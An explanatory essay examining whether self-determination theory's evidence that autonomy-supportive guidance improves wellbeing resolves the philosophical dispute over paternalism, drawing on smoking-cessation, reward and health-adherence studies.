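# Does supporting people's autonomy improve their wellbeing, and does that settle the dispute over paternalism?

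## The dispute over paternalism and the psychological theory brought to it

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice, or taking it over, for that person's own good and without consent. Governments do this when they make motorcyclists wear helmets, and doctors do it when they keep a bad diagnosis from a patient to spare her distress. Philosophers disagree about when, if ever, it is permissible. Since the 1970s psychologists have gathered evidence that bears on the disagreement, most of it within self-determination theory (SDT). Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began this theory of motivation, which holds that people do well when they experience autonomy, competence and relatedness, and that pressure tends to hinder this. If that is right, an adviser who respects people's choices may also be doing what is best for them, and much of the dispute would be unnecessary.

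A woman who has smoked a pack a day since school might ask an adviser for help. The adviser can pressure her by warning her, shaming her and demanding that she quit by a date he sets. He can persuade her by asking what she wants, giving her reasons, offering several ways to quit and leaving the decision with her. Or he can answer her questions and otherwise leave her alone.

*Presenting the Facts About Smoking to Adolescents* (Williams, Cox and colleagues, 1999) describes two 20-minute talks for American high school students, one that pressed them not to smoke and one that tried to persuade them. In the "fear-and-demand" talk, a physician showed slides of disease and death, including a lung from an autopsy, and repeatedly told the students not to start smoking and to quit at once if they had. In "It's Your Choice", the slides covered tobacco advertising and nicotine addiction, and the physician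 told the students that smoking was an adult decision that each of them had to make. Both talks advised against smoking. An adviser who persuades still tells the smoker what he thinks she should do.

### What counts as paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions. An act or omission is paternalistic towards someone if it interferes with their liberty or autonomy, is done without their consent, and is done only because of a belief that it will improve their welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good. An adviser who falsely tells the smoker that a scan found a shadow on her lung meets all three. A warning label on the packet and honest persuasion are not paternalistic, because neither interferes with anyone's liberty or autonomy.

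Pressing the smoker is harder to classify. By asking for help she consented to something, but hardly to being shamed. Whether shaming her interferes with her liberty depends on how broadly one reads the first condition. *Internal and External Paternalism* reads it broadly, counting interference with a person's decision-making as well as limits on what she may do. On that reading, heavy pressure can be paternalistic even though the smoker remains free to buy another packet. The broad reading is more useful for advisers, who seldom have the power to forbid anything.

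Soft paternalism permits interference only where the person's choice is not fully voluntary, while hard paternalism sometimes permits it even where the choice is fully voluntary. The stock example, from John Stuart Mill, is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge whom nobody can warn because he speaks another language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and let him cross if he knows and still wants to, whereas a hard paternalist might go on holding him. If the smoker believes that her brand is harmless, a soft paternalist has grounds to step in. If she understands the risk and prefers to smoke, only a hard paternalist may override her.

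Nicotine makes it difficult to say whether smoking is voluntary. According to a slide in the "It's Your Choice" talk, 95 of every 100 high school smokers say they will quit within five years of graduation, but only 25 succeed. A smoker who repeatedly tries and fails to quit knows what she is doing each time she lights up, but her choice is not plainly voluntary.

The encyclopedia entry also distinguishes mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. A weak paternalist interferes only when someone has chosen means that will defeat her own ends, while a strong paternalist will also override ends he considers mistaken. A smoker who asks for help quitting has already chosen the end, so her adviser need not. But if she says halfway through that, on reflection, she would rather have the cigarettes than the extra years, the adviser would have to choose the end for her to keep pressing her to quit.

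### Two complaints against it

In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) describes two different objections that critics raise against paternalism. The harm complaint is that allowing paternalism leaves people worse off over time than a flat ban would. The respect complaint is that paternalism violates a right of autonomy, whatever its consequences.

The harm complaint rests on facts about what happens to people, so it is only as strong as the evidence for it. The person who interferes may misjudge what is good for the other, as Mill argued in 1859, or the interference may itself do damage, for instance if the smoker stops telling her doctor the truth. Even if paternalism usually does more harm than good, how far the complaint applies depends on whether anyone can identify the exceptions in advance. If someone can, and allowing them causes no further trouble, the complaint does not apply in those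 cases. If no one can, a flat rule against paternalism may do best overall, even though it also forbids some interference that would have helped.

The complaint that paternalism is disrespectful can hold even when paternalism benefits the person. In *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, Darwall (2006) imagines a middle-aged daughter who visits her parents and is urged, over her protests, to eat her broccoli. The parents give full weight to the part autonomy plays in her wellbeing and still conclude that she will be better off eating it. Darwall thinks they would almost certainly be wrong, but he would object even if they were right, because they fail to recognize her authority to decide such things for herself. The stakes are higher in medicine. Wall notes in *Autonomy and Options* that many people think a physician must respect a patient's autonomous refusal of life-sustaining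 treatment even when the treatment would clearly serve the patient's interests.

The two complaints become harder to tell apart if a person's good is defined more broadly. If being treated as an independent agent is itself part of what makes a life go well, then paternalism always makes its target worse off in some respect, and no measurement of health or mood could show otherwise. That may be partly true, but it makes the harm complaint easier to defend because evidence could no longer count against part of it. It is better to use "wellbeing" to mean how well a person's life goes for that person, which most of the psychological studies measure by asking people about their mood and their satisfaction with life.

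The respect complaint draws on the moral philosophy of Immanuel Kant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) explains that, for Kant, persons can set their own ends and govern their conduct by reason, and this gives them a dignity that they neither earn nor lose. Kant's principle is to treat humanity "never simply as a means but always at the same time as an end". Respect in this sense differs from admiration, because the adviser owes it to the smoker however foolish he thinks her habit. Later Kantians infer that he must not coerce her, deceive her or treat her paternalistically. Many add positive duties, such as reasoning with her and protecting her capacity to decide, and some of them accept that protecting it may require intervening when her current decisions put her autonomy at risk.

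### Self-determination theory in outline

The research began with a 1971 experiment that *A Self-Determination Theory account of Self-Authorship* (Arvanitis and Kalliris, 2017) describes as a classic. Deci rewarded participants for an activity they already found interesting, and their interest in the activity for its own sake fell, although a reward might be expected to add to their motivation. Deci and Ryan built self-determination theory from results of this kind, and researchers have since applied it to schools, clinics, workplaces and sport.

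The theory centres on three needs. Ryan and Deci (2017), in *Self-Determination Theory*, define a need as a nutrient essential for growth, integrity and wellbeing, and compare going without one to going without vitamin C, which causes scurvy whether or not the person cares about vitamins. Competence is the need to feel effective and able to master things. Relatedness is the need to feel connected to others, to matter to them and to contribute something. Autonomy is the need to regulate one's own experience and action, and a person acts autonomously when she endorses what she is doing. Ryan and Deci explicitly distinguish this from independence. A smoker who gladly leaves the choice of treatment to her doctor can be autonomous in their sense, while one who quits alone, out of shame, is not. They are describing an experience, and having it does not mean that a person also has the power to decide.

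Autonomy support is guidance that takes the person's perspective, gives reasons, offers choice and avoids pressure. *Interpersonal Supports for Basic Psychological Needs* (Slemp, Field and colleagues, 2024) lists the behaviours that researchers look for: providing options, explaining why a request matters, acknowledging the person's feelings, letting her decide how to carry something out, and avoiding rewards, punishments and words like "must" and "should". Controlling guidance pressures people through commands, shame, threats or rewards offered for compliance. According to SDT, autonomy support helps because it satisfies the three needs and so lets people take on a goal as their own. Slemp and colleagues pooled 881 independent samples with 443,556 participants and found that support for the needs was associated with higher wellbeing and, more weakly, with better performance.

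In their main study of the two talks about smoking, for example, Williams and colleagues randomly assigned students within each gym class to one talk or the other. Students found the "It's Your Choice" talk more supportive of their autonomy. Whichever talk they heard, students who found it supportive tended to gain autonomous motivation for not smoking, and those with larger gains reported larger reductions in smoking four months later. Because the talks were randomly assigned, the talk itself can explain the difference in how supportive students found it. The link between motivation and smoking has weaker support because changes in motivation were not randomly assigned. A student who was already on the way to giving up might have reported both more autonomous motivation and fewer cigarettes.

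### The convergence claim

Some writers have applied the theory to the policy debate. Arvanitis and Kalliris use it to explain what living by one's own judgment consists of psychologically, and what the law would have to do to support it. *Self-determination theory and public policy* (2006) argues that policies that promote autonomous choice are often more effective at changing behaviour than coercion, especially when judged broadly and over the long term. The convergence claim goes further and holds that respecting people's choices is also the best way to promote their wellbeing, so the two aims do not conflict. The argument for this claim needs four premises.

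1. Autonomy support satisfies a person's needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness better than controlling guidance does.
2. Greater need satisfaction makes a person better off.
3. An adviser respects a person's choices by giving autonomy support and leaving the decision with that person.
4. Whatever a person loses by choosing badly, when the adviser leaves the decision with her, is smaller than what she gains through premises 1 and 2.

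Conclusion: respecting people's choices is also what best promotes their wellbeing, and the two aims do not conflict.

Premises 1 and 2 are psychological and causal, so showing that people who feel supported also tend to be happier is not enough to establish them. Premise 3 is philosophical, and no trial could confirm it. It is also less secure than it looks. On a common view, respecting a competent adult's will about her own good means doing what she wills because she wills it. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, argues that this is not always so. An adviser could also use every supportive behaviour on the list to get the smoker to do what the adviser had already decided on, and it is doubtful that this would be respect.

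The argument depends most on premise 4. Suppose that the smoker, gently persuaded, enjoys her appointments, feels understood and goes on smoking, whereas under pressure she would have resented the adviser and quit. Persuasion better satisfies her psychological needs, but pressure is better for her health. Under premise 4, persuasion is better on balance in every such case. The "often" in the policy thesis is much weaker. Stepping back is less of a threat to the claim because it also leaves the decision with the smoker, so respect and welfare would still agree if she did best when left alone.

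Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, lists respect, autonomy, responsibility and wellbeing as separate reasons that philosophers give for valuing choice. Because these reasons are separate, they may favour different actions.

### Reading the effect sizes

Studies of premises 1 and 2 mostly report their results as one of two kinds of number.

A correlation, written r, describes how closely two measurements go together across people. It runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect straight line). Height and weight among adults correlate at about 0.45. If both are normally distributed, this means that about 65 of every 100 people who are taller than the median are also heavier than the median, compared with 50 if height and weight were unrelated. At r = 0.3 the figure is about 60. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measurement that a straight-line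 relation with the other accounts for, so 0.3 corresponds to 9%. The Greek letter ρ stands for the correlation in the whole population, which researchers estimate by pooling studies. They often correct the estimate for the unreliability of questionnaires, which makes it larger than the raw r. Neither number shows what causes what. If patients who rate their doctor as supportive are also happier, the doctor's support may have made them happier, or happier people may give more favorable ratings.

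A standardized difference, d, compares the averages of two groups, such as smokers who received supportive guidance and smokers who received the usual kind. It is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals within a group spread around their average. Men are about 13 centimetres taller than women on average, and heights within each sex have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, so d is roughly 1.9 and about 97 men in 100 are taller than the average woman. Differences between styles of guidance are usually far smaller. At d = 0.5, 69 in 100 people in the better-off group score above the other group's average, and at d = 0.2, 58 do. The variant g corrects d for small samples, lowering it by about 4% when each group has ten members and by almost nothing when each has hundreds.

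When people are randomly assigned to different kinds of guidance, d can support a causal conclusion about the average effect. But premise 4 is about each person, and d does not show how the effect varies from person to person. A d of 0.5 could mean that everyone gained a moderate amount, or that most people gained a lot while some ended up worse off than they would have been under pressure.

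## How autonomy-supportive guidance is supposed to work

The first two premises of the argument for convergence summarize a longer causal chain. When an adviser is supportive, the person he advises feels more autonomous, more competent and more connected to others. She then comes to endorse the goal he recommended, which SDT researchers call internalization. Once she acts because she values the goal, her motivation is autonomous. She should then persist when nobody is checking on her, and feel better. Slemp and colleagues describe the whole chain, but their pooled figures cover only the direct links, such as the one between support and wellbeing. They did not test whether support works through the intermediate steps.

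### What a supportive adviser does

Patrick and Williams (2012), in *Self-determination theory: its application to health behavior*, turn autonomy support into things a doctor can do in a consultation. Besides giving reasons, offering methods that are known to work and avoiding pressure, the doctor should:

- ask for the patient's views and feelings before recommending anything, for instance how she expects to get through a stressful day without cigarettes
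- back the choices and first steps that the patient makes herself
- explore how the change bears on what she wants from life.

Support for competence helps her succeed at what she has taken on. The doctor expresses confidence in her, identifies obstacles with her, teaches her skills and sets a challenging but achievable plan. This support matters most after a failure. If she lasts two weeks and then smokes after a bad day at work, he can point out that she now knows she can go two weeks without smoking and knows one of her triggers. He supports relatedness by showing warmth, interest and a regard for her that does not depend on whether she quits.

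Slemp and colleagues found that support for competence and support for relatedness each helped predict need satisfaction even after they controlled for autonomy support. A doctor who overrides a patient can still be warm and build her confidence, so paternalists may also be able to provide some of the benefit of good guidance. SDT researchers would reply that the needs are hard to separate. Patrick and Williams cite evidence that people come to feel truly competent at something only if they do it willingly, and the theory also holds that closeness depends on feeling that the other person supports one's autonomy.

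### Firm advice without pressure

Supporting people's autonomy is compatible with giving them structure, meaning clear expectations, consistent rules and informative feedback. Slemp and colleagues count structure as part of support for competence. A doctor who tells the smoker to do whatever she likes puts no pressure on her, but doesn't help her either. In *We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True*, a review of 60 meta-analyses, Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues (2022) argue that a deadline or constraint feels less controlling when it comes with a reason, some choice or an acknowledgement of how the person feels.

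Williams and Deci (2001), in *Activating patients for smoking cessation through physician autonomy support*, varied the style of counselling but kept its content the same in a randomized trial with 27 physicians and 336 smokers. Each physician counselled some patients in a supportive style and others in a controlling one, as randomly assigned, and followed the same standard steps for advising smokers with all of them.

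A doctor with a controlling style might tell the smoker:

> "You have to stop. You've known for years what this is doing to you, and your children will suffer for it. You're going on the patch, you'll quit by the first of the month, and I'll see you the week after. If you've smoked by then, I'll know you weren't serious."

A doctor with a supportive style could give the same advice:

> "I strongly advise you to stop smoking completely, by the first of the month if you can. Your breathing test is worse than last year's, and stopping is the best way to slow the decline. You told me cigarettes get you through night shifts, so I don't expect this to be easy. I'd suggest the patch, but there are tablets and groups that work as well. What do you think would suit you? I'd like to see you the week after, whether or not you've smoked."

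Both doctors recommend that she quit on the same date, use the patch and come back for a visit. The second states his view just as clearly, but he also explains his reasons, takes her difficulty seriously and does not make his goodwill depend on whether she succeeds. He also leaves her free to refuse, which the usual lists of supportive behaviours do not strictly require. Slemp and colleagues' list, for example, has the adviser let people decide how to do something, so a doctor could follow it fully without letting the patient decide whether to quit.

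### How an outside goal becomes one's own

SDT researchers arrange motives by how far the person has internalized the goal, from acting only because of outside pressure to doing the activity for its own sake. Patrick and Williams use smokers who want to quit to illustrate the four kinds of motivation between amotivation and intrinsic motivation, and their examples apply to the pack-a-day smoker with little change.

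| Kind of motivation | The smoker's reason |
|---|---|
| Amotivation | She sees no point in quitting, or doubts that she could, and does not try. |
| External | Her employer is offering $800 to staff who stop, or a surgeon will not operate until she does. |
| Introjected | She would feel guilty if a long illness and an early death put her family through turmoil. |
| Identified | She believes that quitting is important. |
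| Integrated | Quitting fits the rest of what she values, such as regular exercise and more years with her family. |
| Intrinsic | She enjoys the activity for its own sake. |

External and introjected motivation are both controlled, although with introjected motivation the pressure comes from inside. The last three kinds are autonomous. Few people enjoy not smoking in itself, so someone giving up cigarettes is unlikely to be intrinsically motivated, and the most her doctor can hope for is that quitting becomes integrated with her other aims. Her motives will probably be mixed. She may want the $800, dread the guilt and believe in the goal, and the balance may shift from week to week.

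The theory explains persistence by people's reasons for changing. A smoker who quits for the $800 loses her reason once she has been paid. One who quits out of guilt still feels the pressure at home, but she can also relieve it by avoiding the subject or the doctor. If she has come to value quitting, she still has her reason when nobody is checking on her. Need satisfaction is supposed to help her come to value it, because people adopt others' goals more readily when they feel understood, able to succeed and free from pressure.

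Howard, Gagné and Bureau (2017), in *Testing a Continuum Structure of Self-Determined Motivation*, checked whether the kinds of motivation line up in this order. They pooled 486 samples, with more than 205,000 people who had filled in one of 13 established questionnaires. If the kinds lie along a continuum, neighbouring kinds should correlate more strongly with each other than kinds further apart do, and on the whole they did. The order held across work, education, sport and exercise, although the distances between the kinds varied a good deal from sample to sample.

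Integrated motivation was the exception, because Howard and colleagues could not separate it from identified motivation. The correlations among identified, integrated and intrinsic motivation ran from 0.82 to 0.91 after correction for unreliable measurement. The questionnaires do not detect the difference between believing that quitting is important and fitting it into one's other values, though that difference may be real. Introjected motivation was also less clearly "controlled" than its label suggests. It lay about midway between external and identified motivation, perhaps because the questions cover pride as well as shame.

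This affects how one should read many of the studies, because researchers often combine the scores into a single number, the relative autonomy index:

2 × intrinsic + identified − introjected − 2 × external

Someone who scores 7 on all four scales gets zero, and so does someone who scores 1 on all four, although the first has many reasons to act and the second has hardly any. The formula also gives guilt a negative weight and external pressure a negative weight twice as large. Howard and colleagues doubt both weights, because introjected motivation correlated at 0.60 with identified motivation, and earlier work by Howard found external motivation to be closer to neutral. Even a perfect continuum would show only how people's answers correlate, not that a smoker who starts out quitting for money will come to value quitting, which is what internalization means.

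### Testing the later links

Evidence on the later links is plentiful but mostly correlational. Ryan and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 344 samples of students in which those who valued or enjoyed their studies tended to perform better and feel better. Introjected motivation predicted persistence only weakly and was associated with lower wellbeing on several measures, while external motivation was generally unrelated to performance or persistence. Patrick and Williams cite one study that found a similar pattern among people required to attend an eight-week alcohol programme. Those with more autonomous motivation for treatment attended more often and were more likely to finish. Internalization may therefore be possible even when people have no choice about attending, but those whose drinking was easier to treat might have found the programme easier to endorse.

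*Facilitating autonomous motivation for smoking cessation* (2002) tests the whole chain. Physicians counselled smokers in either a supportive or a controlling style. Smokers rated the supportive style as more supportive, those who felt supported had more autonomous motivation, and those with more autonomous motivation were more likely to have quit at 6, 12 and 30 months. But counselling style had no direct effect on quit rates.

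The two results are compatible. In a simple linear model, the effect of a chain is the product of the strengths of its links. If three links each had a standardized strength of 0.3, and the style affected quitting in no other way, its effect on quitting would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.03. A trial would need roughly 10,000 people to detect that reliably. The theory could therefore be right about every step and still be of little use to a doctor who wants his patients to quit. An explanation less favorable to the theory is that one of the later links is not causal, and the same doubt applies to the school talks about smoking.

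### The dispute over rewards

The claim that control can backfire came from experiments on rewards. In a 1971 study, Deci paid students a dollar for each of four puzzles they finished within a time limit. After the payments stopped, the students did less of the activity of their own accord. In 1973, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett studied nursery school children who already liked drawing. Children who had been promised a "good player" award for drawing later drew less in their free time, but those who received the award as a surprise did not.

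According to SDT, a reward can tell people that they did well, which supports their sense of competence, but it can also feel like the reason they are doing the task, which undermines their sense of autonomy. People who didn't expect a reward cannot have done the task to get it. Praise usually informs people more than it pressures them, so it should help unless the person giving it is plainly using it to steer them.

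Behaviourist critics doubted that rewards did much to reduce intrinsic motivation. Cameron and Pierce pooled the experiments in 1994 and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce it, that teachers had no reason to resist incentive schemes, and that psychologists should abandon the part of the theory that predicted a reduction. Eisenberger and Cameron made the same argument in 1996 in *American Psychologist*, a much more widely read journal, and called the effect largely a myth.

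Deci, Koestner and Ryan answered with a new analysis of 128 experiments, *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999). They found that tangible rewards reduced how much people chose to do the activity afterwards (d = −0.34) and that praise increased it (d = 0.33). With the reduction from tangible rewards, about 63 in 100 unrewarded people would choose to do the activity more than the average rewarded person. The reduction came from rewards that people expected and had to earn by doing, finishing or excelling at the activity.

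In a later article, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, went through the earlier analysis study by study. Their main charges were these:

- **Unsuitable comparison groups.** In one study, Cameron and Pierce compared rewarded children with a group whom the experimenter had deliberately ignored, avoiding eye contact although the two were alone in the room. These children then showed unusually little interest, which made the rewards look better.
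- **Misclassified rewards.** They repeatedly coded payment for each finished puzzle as payment for taking part.
- **Premature measurement.** Some of their measures of intrinsic motivation came from the period when the reward was still on offer.
- **Mistakes in calculation.** They recorded one effect as d = 2.80 when it should have been 0.22.
- **Missing data.** They left out all dissertations and some published studies, and discarded about 20% of the effects as outliers. The new analysis discarded about 4%.

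They also combined interesting tasks with dull ones, for which people had little motivation to lose. That alone does not explain the disagreement, because every negative effect on freely chosen behaviour remained when Deci and colleagues added the dull tasks back in.

According to Ryan and colleagues, Eisenberger and his co-authors still rejected the theory in their 1999 reply but did not contest the errors. Ryan was a party to the dispute, but the errors are specific enough to check against the original studies. Cameron, Banko and Pierce published another meta-analysis in 2001, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues*. Deci and colleagues have the better case on the narrow question, because expected, tangible rewards do reduce how much people go on to do something they already enjoyed. The effect on self-reported interest was much smaller (d = −0.07).

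Most of these experiments offered rewards for puzzles or drawing, which is quite different from a doctor shaming a patient. The closest evidence on style comes from five studies of praise. Praise used to inform raised later interest (d = 0.66), while praise used to control lowered it (d = −0.44). This supports the theory's central idea that the same words can help or harm depending on how people take them, but there were only five studies, and the participants were still doing tasks they liked.

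Promberger and Marteau (2013), in *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, accept that rewards undermine motivation for simple tasks that people already do with enthusiasm, but they found no evidence of this for health behaviours. A smoker trying to quit has no comparable enjoyment to lose. In a review of 19 trials that they cite, paying smokers to quit raised quit rates while the payments lasted. Afterwards the paid smokers did no worse than the others, and in the largest trial their quit rate was still higher at 15 months. SDT classes a reward used to get people to do something as controlling guidance, but here it seems to have helped some people stop smoking, whatever its effect on their sense of autonomy.

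## What health care trials found about adherence and health

The experiments on rewards and praise changed one thing at a time, but health researchers have mostly tested whole programmes, in which a trained doctor, nurse or physiotherapist gives patients reasons and options, builds their confidence and treats them warmly. They judge these programmes largely by whether patients exercise, stop smoking or follow the recommended treatment, which is called adherence.

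Ng, Ntoumanis and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Determination Theory Applied to Health Contexts*, were the first to pool this research. Across 184 data sets, patients who felt supported by their practitioner reported more need satisfaction, and patients with more need satisfaction and autonomous motivation tended to be healthier. Most of the studies were not experiments. Patrick and Williams describe a study of this kind that followed severely obese patients through a 26-week weight-loss programme. Those with more autonomous reasons for taking part came to more sessions and lost more weight, and their motivation still predicted their weight more than a year after the programme ended. Patients who felt supported by the staff also lost more, but losing weight may have led them to think better of the staff.

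Ng and colleagues also estimated the strength of each link in the chain from support to health, and Ntoumanis, Ng and colleagues (2020) report the figures in *A meta-analysis of self-determination theory-informed intervention studies in the health domain*. Support predicted competence at 0.33, and competence predicted psychological health at 0.39, giving that route a strength of 0.33 × 0.39, or about 0.13. The route through felt autonomy and autonomous motivation is far weaker, at 0.41 × 0.13 × 0.06, or about 0.003. If these correlations reflect causes, they are a problem for the convergence claim, because a paternalist can also help people feel competent.

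### Two reviews of the trials

Ntoumanis and colleagues then pooled 73 studies that had tested a programme based on SDT against a comparison group. The studies included 30,088 people, and 58 were randomized. Most of the programmes aimed to increase physical activity. A positive number means the programme group did better than the comparison group.

| Outcome | End of treatment (g) | Last follow-up (g) |
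|---|---|---|
| Health behaviour | 0.45 (49 studies) | 0.28 (28 studies) |
| Psychological health | 0.29 (22 studies) | 0.14, not significant (10 studies) |
| Physical health | 0.04, not significant (16 studies) | 0.28 (14 studies) |

About 67 in 100 people in the programmes did better than the average person in the comparison groups when g = 0.45, and about 61 in 100 did when g = 0.28. The right-hand column combines results from final follow-ups held between one week and 30 months after treatment.

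Physical health seems to improve only later. Ntoumanis and colleagues plausibly suggest that people have to keep up a new habit for some time before their bodies benefit, but the pattern is fragile. Removing one outlying study at each time point raises the effect at the end of treatment to 0.13, making it significant, and lowers the effect at follow-up to 0.25, which is no longer significant.

The result for psychological health matters more to the convergence claim because it is closest to wellbeing. The effect was clearly positive at the end of treatment but uncertain at follow-up, when the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.36. The ten studies are therefore consistent with both no lasting benefit and one as large as at the end of treatment.

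The programmes changed much of what they were meant to change. By the end of treatment, people felt more supported (g = 0.64), more autonomous (0.37) and more competent (0.31), and they had more autonomous motivation (0.30). Ntoumanis and colleagues found no clear effect on relatedness or controlled motivation. Patients seem to have gained their own reasons for changing without losing the guilt and pressure they already felt.

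In *Self-determination theory interventions for health behavior change*, Sheeran, Wright and colleagues (2020) looked only at randomized trials. Across 65 tests of programmes based on this theory, the average effect on health behaviour was d = 0.23. The averages for smoking, alcohol, diet, physical activity and sedentary behaviour ranged from 0.16 to 0.29. The average effect was still at least 0.15 after they corrected for the tendency of small studies and published studies to report larger effects.

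Effects of this size are small but could be worth having. If 10 in 100 smokers would quit without the programme, then on a standard conversion about 14 would quit with it at a d of 0.23, and about 13 at a d of 0.15.

### Why the reviews disagree

Much of the gap between 0.45 and 0.23 probably comes from study design. Fifteen of the 73 studies in the larger review, about a fifth, were quasi-experiments, in which researchers compare groups without assigning people to them at random. Quasi-experiments found effects on behaviour at the end of treatment that were 0.57 larger than those in randomized trials. If these studies also supplied about a fifth of the results on behaviour, the randomized trials alone would average roughly 0.34. Ntoumanis worked on both reviews, so the gap doesn't reflect a disagreement between supporters and critics of the theory.

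Two other choices by Ntoumanis and colleagues probably raised the larger estimate. When a study tested several versions of a programme, they compared the group that received the most supportive techniques with the group that received the fewest. They also found signs that small studies were inflating the effects on behaviour and psychological health but, unlike Sheeran and colleagues, did not adjust the averages for this. For a doctor considering such a programme, 0.15 to 0.25 is a better guide to its likely effect than 0.45.

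Even that may overstate the effect where patients report on themselves. Only 26% of the studies in the larger review kept participants from knowing which treatment they were getting, and only 4% did so for the people delivering it. A patient who liked her counsellor may overstate a little how much she exercised that week. Effects on psychological health at follow-up were also much smaller in studies where the staff enrolling patients could not foresee which group the next patient would join, though that comparison includes only ten studies.

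### Three trials up close

Williams, McGregor and colleagues (2006), in *Testing a self-determination theory intervention for motivating tobacco cessation*, randomly assigned 1,006 smokers either to an intensive programme based on SDT or to the care available in their community. Smokers in the programme felt more supported, had more autonomous motivation and felt more able to quit, and more of them stopped smoking. The researchers concluded that the trial supported a causal role for autonomy support. The trial does show that the programme helped people quit, but people in the programme also had more contact and used more medication, and either could explain part of the difference in quitting.

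The second trial took place in four emergency departments in Hong Kong, where patients with minor complaints often wait for hours. Li, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of a Brief Self-determination Theory–Based Smoking Cessation Intervention for Smokers*, randomly assigned 1,571 of these patients to either a leaflet or brief advice from a retired nurse. After six months, 6.7% of the advice group had stopped smoking according to breath and saliva tests, compared with 2.8% of the leaflet group. After a year, the figures were 7.0% and 3.7%. At six months, the advice group also scored slightly higher on health-related quality of life, with 0.71 compared with 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1.

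The nurses asked about the patient's smoking, warned that smoking kills one in two smokers, advised quitting now and referred the patient to a telephone hotline. They also let patients choose between stopping at once and cutting down gradually, which is the part that most clearly follows the theory. The warning about death and the instruction to quit now would have fit in the "fear-and-demand" talk that American students heard. Li and colleagues do not list autonomy support or autonomous motivation among their outcomes, so we can't tell whether patients felt less pressured than they would have with ordinary advice.

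The confirmed quit rates also depend on who came back for the tests. At six months, 12.2% of the advice group and 9.3% of the leaflet group said they had stopped smoking, a much smaller relative gap than in the confirmed rates. Only half of these self-declared quitters took the tests, and the researchers counted the rest as smokers. The published totals imply that at least 55% of the self-declared quitters in the advice group were tested, and at most 44% of those in the leaflet group. Some of the difference in confirmed quitting may therefore be a difference in willingness to be tested. The self-reported gap was larger at a year (13.0% against 8.5%), so the advice probably did some good.

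The third trial, CONNECT, came closer to isolating the effect of how practitioners talk to patients. It concerned people with chronic low back pain, who often fail to do the exercises their physiotherapist recommends. Lonsdale, Hall and colleagues (2012) set out the plan in *Communication style and exercise compliance in physiotherapy (CONNECT)*. Six of twelve public clinics in Dublin, chosen at random, would send their physiotherapists to eight hours of communication training. The training would teach them to ask open questions, offer treatment options, agree on achievable goals with the patient, plan for obstacles and provide a diary for recording progress. Physiotherapists at all twelve clinics would attend a one-hour refresher on treating back pain. Patients would not know whether their physiotherapist had received the communication training.

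*Communication Skills Training for Practitioners to Increase Patient Adherence to Home-based Rehabilitation* (Lonsdale, Hall and colleagues, 2017) reports results for 255 patients. Raters who did not know which physiotherapists had been trained listened to recordings of 24 first sessions and scored the trained ones as far more supportive (d = 2.27). Patients of trained physiotherapists also said they followed the advice more closely (d = 0.28). At 24 weeks, the main time point, this difference was no longer significant, although it had barely shrunk (d = 0.25). The trial may have been too small to detect an effect of this size, since the researchers had planned for one of 0.4.

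The other results were mostly disappointing. The training had no significant effect on the share of prescribed exercises that patients reported doing, their physical activity, or how cooperative their physiotherapists found them. It also had no significant overall effect on pain, function or quality of life. Pain eased over time in both groups. Women treated by trained physiotherapists had clearly better function at the end than other women, while men improved in both groups. The researchers had not predicted this difference, and nothing they measured explained it, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

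According to SDT, support works because the patient experiences it. In this trial, patients rated the trained physiotherapists only slightly higher for support than the others (6.70 versus 6.55 out of 7). Their autonomous motivation did not rise, but it had little room to, averaging more than 6.6 out of 7 at the start. Their confidence that they could follow the advice did rise (d = 0.66). However, the trained physiotherapists had also given more advice about particular back exercises and about fear of movement, and better instruction could explain the gain in confidence even if autonomy contributed nothing.

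### Surveys of patients in 2026

Recent studies of adherence have reported stronger links than the trials did, but they are cross-sectional, meaning that researchers measured everything at one time. Verrastro, Saladino and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy-Supportive Healthcare, Medication Adherence, and Life Satisfaction in Adolescents with Epilepsy*, surveyed 1,219 Italian teenagers. Those who found their care more supportive also reported taking their medicine more reliably (r = 0.36) and being more satisfied with their lives (also 0.36). At that strength, about 62 in 100 teenagers who rate their care above the median also report above-median adherence. The links remained after the researchers adjusted for seizure frequency and the number of drugs taken. However, the teenagers answered all the questions in one sitting, so their mood that day could have affected every answer.

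Long-term drug treatment for breast cancer is a harder test of adherence, because it can last for years and have unpleasant side effects. Between 30% and 50% of patients taking hormone treatment after their initial treatment stop within five years. Georgescu, Gigout and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous motivation and adherence intention in long-term breast cancer treatment*, surveyed 412 women in France. Autonomous motivation strongly predicted whether they intended to continue (β = 0.69, where β is the strength of a link in a statistical model), while controlled motivation did not (β = 0.02). The researchers conclude that autonomous motivation is what sustains adherence, but their study cannot show this, because it measured intentions rather than tablets taken and included only women who were still on treatment.

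### Which part of the programme does the work

Ntoumanis and colleagues looked for 17 supportive techniques in the programmes they reviewed, of which seven support competence, six autonomy and four relatedness. The average programme used 7.4 more of these techniques than its comparison group did. A benefit could come from any of them, or from spending more time with someone who pays attention.

In *A meta-analysis of techniques to promote motivation for health behaviour change*, Gillison, Rouse and colleagues (2019) tested whether programmes that used a particular technique had larger effects on need satisfaction. Across the 74 studies, programmes had large effects on feelings of autonomy (g = 0.81), moderate effects on competence (0.63) and small effects on relatedness (0.28). One-to-one programmes raised competence much more than group programmes did. But individual techniques made little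 difference on their own, which the reviewers took to support the view that techniques have to work in combination.

The techniques may work together, since a choice between treatments may mean little to a patient who has been given no reasons for either. But if so, programmes that used more of them should have done better, and Ntoumanis and colleagues found no such pattern in behaviour or health. The lack of separate effects could equally mean that most of the techniques matter little and that patients respond to attention and competent advice.

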